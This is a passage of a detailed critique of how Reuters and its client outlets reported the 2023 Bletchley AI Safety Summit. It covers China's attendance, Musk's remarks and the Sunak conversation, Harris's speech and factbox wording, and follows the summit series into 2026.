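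Drexel also noted that Wu had defended the open release of AI models. Coulter and Sandle ended their analysis with several paragraphs on the dangers of open-source AI, which they called a recurring theme of the private discussions. They did not mention Wu's public defense of open release.

RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes Wu at greater length. The Hong Kong broadcaster rewrote the opening of the Reuters story around Wu and credited the agency at the end, so it is unclear whether the quotations came from Reuters. Wu called for AI to remain "always" under human control and for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The second point is interesting because a day later Reuters reported China's absence from an agreement on testing.

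### Was China there on the second day?

On 2 November Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported that China's representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". The Inquirer and other outlets carried the fuller story, which stated more categorically that China "was not present on Thursday". The evidence is strongly against both statements.

Governments met in two separate sessions that day. Under the UK government's programme, published on 16 October, Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her "international counterparts". China was not among the governments that The National (2023) named as due at Sunak's meeting. On 8 November Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Sunak's session was for like-minded countries only, that Donelan's was open to ministers from all 28 countries, and that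 China had "participated fully" in hers. The ministers mainly agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The government's statement about it lists China among the countries represented.

Clifford had helped organise the summit, so he had a reason to make it look orderly. The list in the statement covers the whole summit, so it cannot prove that Wu was in the room on Thursday. But the programme was more than two weeks old by then, and Wu's ministry separately told Reuters that he had attended.

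Reuters published the ministry's account on 3 November. The full story survives on an Indonesian site as Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), and The Japan Times (2023) has the same opening. China said it had attended "a top-level ministerial meeting" on Thursday, although Britain had not listed it and Wu was missing from the official photograph. This was useful reporting, and it contradicted what Reuters had published the day before. The story does not mention the contradiction. It says Wu's participation "has not been previously reported", when Reuters had reported the opposite.

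The story also treats the two meetings as one. After describing the ministerial meeting, it says that Sunak chaired "Thursday's meeting" of like-minded representatives, so a reader would conclude that Wu had sat unacknowledged among the leaders. The Indonesian site's headline makes that claim. In their analysis, Coulter and Sandle correctly reported, citing his ministry, that Wu joined the ministerial roundtable on Thursday but none of the public events.

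The same confusion affected the reporting on testing. Reuters wrote that the Chinese ministry would not say why China "did not agree to the proposal". Clifford said Britain had never meant to put it to China, because the talks concerned security cooperation among allies and because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. Sunak had said something similar at the press conference on 2 November. Asked about China and testing, he said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. Britain is partly to blame for the confusion, because a government spokesperson declined to discuss the participation of individual countries when one sentence about the two meetings would have cleared it up.

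### Two clients at work

The South African site BusinessLIVE (2023) ran the declaration story under the headline "US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’". "Scores" means at least forty, but the story itself gives the correct figure of 28 countries and the EU. The mistake was almost certainly made by BusinessLIVE, not Reuters. The word "sign" is almost certainly BusinessLIVE's here too, since the story's opening uses "agreed". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also changed the verb to "sign" in its heading, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, but printed Reuters' own headline, with "publishes", underneath.

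The body of the BusinessLIVE article starts with the second Reuters version, continues with the Wu and Donelan passages from the main story, and ends with a report of a speech by Kamala Harris, the US vice president. It includes Wu's remark about equal rights but omits the British lawmakers' doubts about China. BusinessLIVE probably combined this material itself, so the article isn't reliable evidence of what Reuters chose to put together.

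China Daily's Hong Kong edition published Reuters' *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (2023) in almost the same words as Stabroek News. Reuters wrote this version before its main story, and it never contained the main story's passages about distrust of Beijing and lawmakers who wanted China kept out, so their absence is not evidence of political editing. The Hong Kong editors' visible additions were a photograph, a sentence repeated as a display quotation, and links to other articles, one of them headed "China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit".

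The timing is a little more suspicious. Shafaq News' *China, US and EU to cooperate in AI safety summit* (2023), a shortened copy of the main story, is timed at 17:38 GMT on 1 November. China Daily posted the older version at 17:32 Hong Kong time the next day, almost 16 hours later, when the fuller one was widely available. Its editors may have preferred a text without the criticism, or they may have used the first version in their queue. It is unclear from the text which happened, but even if they wanted to avoid the criticism, they did so by choosing between Reuters stories rather than cutting one.

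## The Sunak–Musk conversation and Reuters' closing analysis

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, attended the summit as a guest with no official role. Reuters published a separate story about him on each of the summit's two days. On the evening of 2 November, after the talks had closed, Musk joined Sunak for a conversation at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Coulter and Sandle's analysis of the summit followed on 3 November and was much less enthusiastic than Sunak had been.

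### The referee

On the first day, James reported Musk as saying that the summit wanted to set up a "third-party referee" to watch AI companies and sound the alarm if it had concerns. Musk's words were "what we're really aiming for here", and James took "we" to mean the summit, though it is unclear whom Musk meant. The Bletchley Declaration, which James mentioned further down, provides for no such body, and a sentence saying so would have helped. The idea was Musk's own. According to Reuters' *Factbox-Governments race to regulate AI tools* (2023), he had already called for an American "referee" in September, at a forum attended by more than 60 US senators.

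Musk's referee would also have had less power than a sports referee. It could observe and warn, but Musk did not mention any power to stop a company. He told reporters that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". His proposal was quite close to the design of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

The next day's story on the testing agreement cited two unnamed sources who said Musk had privately told other attendees that governments should not rush to legislate. This account comes from the copy printed by Virgin Radio Dubai, which carries no Reuters credit but matches the agency's text. Musk reportedly suggested that companies using the technology were better placed to find problems and could pass their findings to lawmakers. The remark about legislation is easy to believe, since he had told James much the same in public. The suggestion about companies is harder to reconcile with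 his call for a referee, because the case for an outside observer, which Sunak made in the same story, is that companies may not report their own failures. Musk may have meant businesses that use AI rather than those that build it, which would make the conflict smaller, but Reuters did not explore this.

Musk also had a stake in the answer, because he had launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Reuters listed xAI among the companies at Thursday's sessions without telling readers that it was his. Neither James's story nor the report of the Lancaster House conversation mentions xAI, so their readers saw that Musk was worried about AI but not that he owned a company any referee would have been watching. The Financial Times did explain this, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*. It also reported that some critics suspected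 Musk had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development to give himself time to catch up.

### China first, jobs near the end

*Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots* (Smout, 2023) opens with Musk welcoming China's engagement on AI safety and saying he wanted the country aligned with Britain and the United States. "If they're not participants, it's pointless," Musk said. Smout added that China had given Musk "royal-like treatment" during a visit in May, which might explain why he seemed well disposed toward it. The prediction that AI would end employment as we know it comes in the twelfth of 14 paragraphs.

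Most other outlets reversed that order. The Irish Times and ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time* both led with Musk's claim that there "will come a point where no job is needed". Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) opened with the same prediction and with the "universal high income" that Musk expected everyone to receive. *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'* (Seal, 2023), from the rival agency Bloomberg, led with Musk's renewed support for regulation. A Sky News report reposted by Newsio (2023) began with Sunak urging people to be "comfortable failing" when they start businesses.

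Smout's choice is defensible. Inviting China had been the most disputed decision of the summit, and Musk, the summit's best-known guest, was endorsing it. Musk gave no date for the end of work, so Smout's verb "speculating" is about right. Bloomberg's lead was arguably the most useful for anyone following the policy, but Reuters had reported Musk's remark about a referee the day before. William James, who had reported it, also wrote up Smout's story, so he presumably did not regard Musk's support for a referee as news.

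More seriously, Smout's story left out a cartoon that Musk had posted hours before the conversation on X, the social network he owned. As The Irish Times described it, the cartoon showed Britain, the United States, Europe and China talking about the dangers of AI while secretly thinking about developing it first. That is hard to reconcile with the hope of alignment in Smout's first sentence. At the very least, it suggests that Musk doubted the sincerity of the governments he was praising. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, put the cartoon in the second paragraph and noted that the evening was still amiable.

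Smout also omitted Musk's estimate, which another Reuters story included, that AI was "80 per cent likely to be good, and 20 per cent bad". The remark was loose and Musk didn't define "bad", but Smout should have included the summit's star guest giving a one-in-five chance of a bad outcome, as well as the off-switches for robots.

### How Reuters treated Sunak

Smout's sharpest comment was that Sunak used the occasion for a "not-so-subtle investment pitch". When Musk said that founders needed high rewards for taking high risks, Sunak replied that Britain's tax system supported that. The references to a "gilded room" and a guest "feted by Britain" sound slightly critical too. But Smout quoted no critic, and the same story described the summit as "seen as a big step forward" without saying by whom.

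Others were much harsher. A writer for the New Statesman who was in the room called it a "fawning, softball interview" conducted on Musk's terms. Ed Vaizey, a former culture minister from Sunak's own party, called Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick", The Independent reported. Labour's Jonathan Ashworth told Sky that Sunak was out of touch for talking about giving up secure jobs during a cost-of-living crisis. Even *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), a broadly favourable assessment from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the conversation "oddly deferential".

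Gill also complained that Sunak let Musk's assertions about work go unchallenged, and the New Statesman described Sunak only as laughing obligingly. This is slightly unfair, because Sunak did mildly disagree with his guest. Henshall quoted him replying that work gives people meaning and purpose. Smout's report included neither the reply nor the complaint, so Reuters readers could not judge how hard Sunak had pressed Musk.

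Readers also could not tell from Smout's story that journalists had no chance to press Musk. Smout described an invited audience of "dozens of other business leaders". Sky reported that these business leaders could ask questions but journalists could not, and the New Statesman's writer, seated with the press in the back rows, also said that reporters could ask nothing. ITV added that nobody broadcast the event live and that X streamed it later. According to the New Statesman, X had exclusive rights and other broadcasters had to take its footage. The testing story did mention the later showing on X, but these arrangements belonged in the main report of the conversation, because they show how much control Sunak's office had given to the man he was interviewing.

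### The analysis of 3 November

Coulter and Sandle began by saying that, despite Sunak's "series of landmark agreements", a global plan for overseeing AI was a long way off. They wrote that governments had reached "some consensus" on the need to regulate AI but disagreed about how to do it and who would lead.

The disagreement was real, but the consensus was probably weaker than Reuters suggested, because Sunak opposed rushing to regulate on principle and the declaration committed governments only to policies of their own choosing, which did not have to be laws.

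The best evidence for the disagreement came from the EU. Vera Jourova, a vice president of the European Commission, told reporters that she had come "to sell our AI Act". She did not expect other countries to copy the law in full, but thought the democratic world had to write rules or end up taking them from others. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, worried instead that a single country might own all the technology, companies and skills. Coulter and Sandle presented both as the European response to Sunak's enthusiasm for Musk, but they are separate arguments. Le Maire's concern was American economic power, and a law that makes AI products safer does not by itself produce a European competitor.

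Coulter and Sandle contrasted the Act with Britain's "light-touch approach" but did not explain each side's objections to the other. Sunak wanted to understand the models before legislating, while Jourova feared that delay would let somebody else set the terms. The EU reached a provisional deal on the Act on 8 December, five weeks after the summit. It obliged developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish summaries of their training material. These requirements were binding, unlike anything agreed at Bletchley, though none of them was a test for dangerous capabilities.

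The analysis quoted Musk and Bengio on the dangers of open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. Musk said at Lancaster House that open-source AI would approach or exceed human intelligence and that he didn't "know quite what to do about it". Bengio told Reuters that bad actors could obtain and modify such systems, and that no one could release powerful models this way "and still protect the public with the right guardrails".

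Michael Frank, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* for the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that delegates were sceptical of open models too. He thought they were aiming almost entirely at Llama 2, which Meta had released that year. He also wrote that open release spreads research and makes models easier to inspect, but that nobody can withdraw a model after finding a dangerous ability in it. Coulter and Sandle gave only the case against open release, although Meta was at the summit and could have made the case for it. Bengio's point about guardrails is strong for models that can do serious harm but rather weak for others, and it is hard to settle who decides which kind a model is, and when.

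Coulter and Sandle made a smaller error in reporting Bengio's appointment when they wrote that governments had commissioned the scientific report "as part of the Bletchley Declaration". The declaration supports international research in general terms, but governments backed the report in a separate statement the next day.

### What Harris said

Coulter and Sandle reported that "some suggested" Kamala Harris, the US vice president, had upstaged Sunak. They cited the United States' announcement of its own AI safety institute and a speech Harris gave in London that highlighted short-term risks, "in contrast to the summit's focus on existential threats". The second reason would have puzzled a reader of BusinessLIVE, because the site's Reuters copy of 1 November quoted Harris only on cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said people often called the "existential threats of AI".

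MacAskill and Coulter's full report for Reuters, *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023), covers both subjects, but the client, BusinessLIVE, used only the first five paragraphs, almost word for word. The existential threats come in the third and fourth paragraphs. Harris's call for a broader definition of AI safety that includes bias, discrimination and disinformation does not appear until the twelfth. BusinessLIVE's readers therefore read about the existential threats but not Harris's qualification. Although BusinessLIVE made the cut, Reuters had placed the speech's main argument so late that a routine cut would remove it.

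In the official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) called the existential threats "profound" and said they demanded global action. She then turned to threats "currently causing harm". She suggested it was also existential for a pensioner to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She said safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from humanity as a whole down to individuals.

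The analysis was right about Harris's emphasis but overstated the contrast with Sunak. She did not dismiss the dangers that worried him, and the declaration published that day called bias and privacy critically important. Frank described her speech as a diplomatic version of a complaint from civil society groups, most of which had gathered at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. Coulter and Sandle quoted politicians, executives and one scientist, but nobody from those groups.

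The evidence that Harris "upstaged" Sunak is mixed. She spoke at the US embassy at 1:43 p.m. on the summit's first day and mentioned his event in one sentence. Two sources told MacAskill and Coulter that she had also invited research groups to a closed meeting at the embassy, which meant some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. There is good evidence that this irritated British officials. A source in Britain's technology department said the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily bad, but that officials would "obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

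The analysis relied on Nigel Toon, head of the British chip company Graphcore, who found the timing of the American institute "fascinating" but did not use the word "upstaged". The two leaders were courteous in public. Sunak called the speech "incredibly significant" when he welcomed Harris to Downing Street that day, according to Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*, but compliments at a photo opportunity prove very little. Washington clearly used the occasion for its own announcements, but the idea that it meant to overshadow Sunak remains a guess by people in London.

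### The running list

Reuters also updated a factbox on what governments were doing about AI, and successive versions show which results of the summit it chose to include. The Britain entry on 31 October, the day before the summit, listed Sunak's speech, the planned institute and a data watchdog's notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Cyprus Mail's *Governments race to regulate AI tools* (2023), dated 4 November, added the declaration, £300 million for two research supercomputers, the American institute and Wu's offer to cooperate. It omitted the testing agreement, perhaps because the newspaper was using a text a day or two old.

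By 20 November, another *Factbox-Governments race to regulate AI tools* (2023) listed the testing agreement first in the British entry and the declaration second. It now mentioned the British institute, the one new organisation Britain had built, only in a clause at the end of the sentence about supercomputers. Interaksyon's *Factbox* (2023), from 29 November, no longer included Musk's September call for a referee. On 11 December, Reuters' *Governments race to regulate AI tools* (2023) still included the summit's results, next to the news of the EU's deal.

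Reuters' wording became firmer as it was repeated. On 4 November, Reuters wrote that the countries had signed a declaration "saying countries needed to" establish a common approach on oversight. From 20 November, it wrote that they had signed it "to work together and establish a common approach on oversight". The later version turned an opinion about what was necessary into the purpose of the agreement, and the declaration contains neither. Reuters had already softened this claim in its news story of 2 November, but the older phrase stayed in the factbox for at least five more weeks. Reuters also listed Britain under "Planning regulations" before and after the summit, although its own analysis described the British approach as light.

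Bengio's report and the follow-up summits in South Korea and France do not appear in any of these versions. Reuters may have left out the report because it is a scientific document and not a regulation, but that would not explain why Reuters mentioned a supercomputer.

### The distant hope

The headline on the analysis was "AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope". Reuters almost certainly wrote it, because the American site Lincoln Daily News and the Indian site ThePrint both used it, and ThePrint generates such pages automatically from the agency's feed. Coulter and Sandle's first sentence is more exact than the headline, since it refers to a global plan for overseeing the technology. Governments have since reached several global agreements about AI, but they have not agreed on a plan for overseeing it.

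Matt Clifford had said in advance that the summit would produce no laws or treaties, so Reuters was measuring it against a goal its organisers had already ruled out. Gill used an easier standard and thought the results were near the top of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. Both judgements can be correct. Gill also suspected that British influence had already peaked, a better forecast than most made that week.

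South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. It produced another declaration and an international network of safety institutes, which Donelan credited to the "Bletchley effect", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The network was real cooperation, though between testing bodies rather than regulators.

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, while China and the EU accepted it. Britain said, among other reasons, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. Coulter and Sandle had expected agreement to be difficult and had named Washington, Brussels and Beijing as the rivals, but they had not anticipated that Britain, the host of the first summit, would refuse to sign.

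Bengio's work went better. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the full International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. An update on new capabilities followed in October. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but does not oblige them to act on it. It was still one of the Bletchley summit's most durable results, though readers could not have learned from Reuters' factboxes that it was coming.

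The word "safety" has dropped out of the summits' names. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, and Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the date in July 2026 at a separate meeting, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. Such broad attendance comes closer than Bletchley did to giving every country a say, as Wu demanded, but it makes a detailed common plan harder to write.

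The most important recent step involved only the United States and China. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Reuters reported that they had agreed to "launch a dialogue", as quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). This wording is more cautious than the opening of its 2023 coverage, which said China "agreed to work with" the United States and others to manage the risk. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to continue.

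An incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, and it is more concrete than anything China accepted at Bletchley. But it is only a way for two governments to talk, with no common rules for companies and no inspector. The two governments also did not agree on a name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue".
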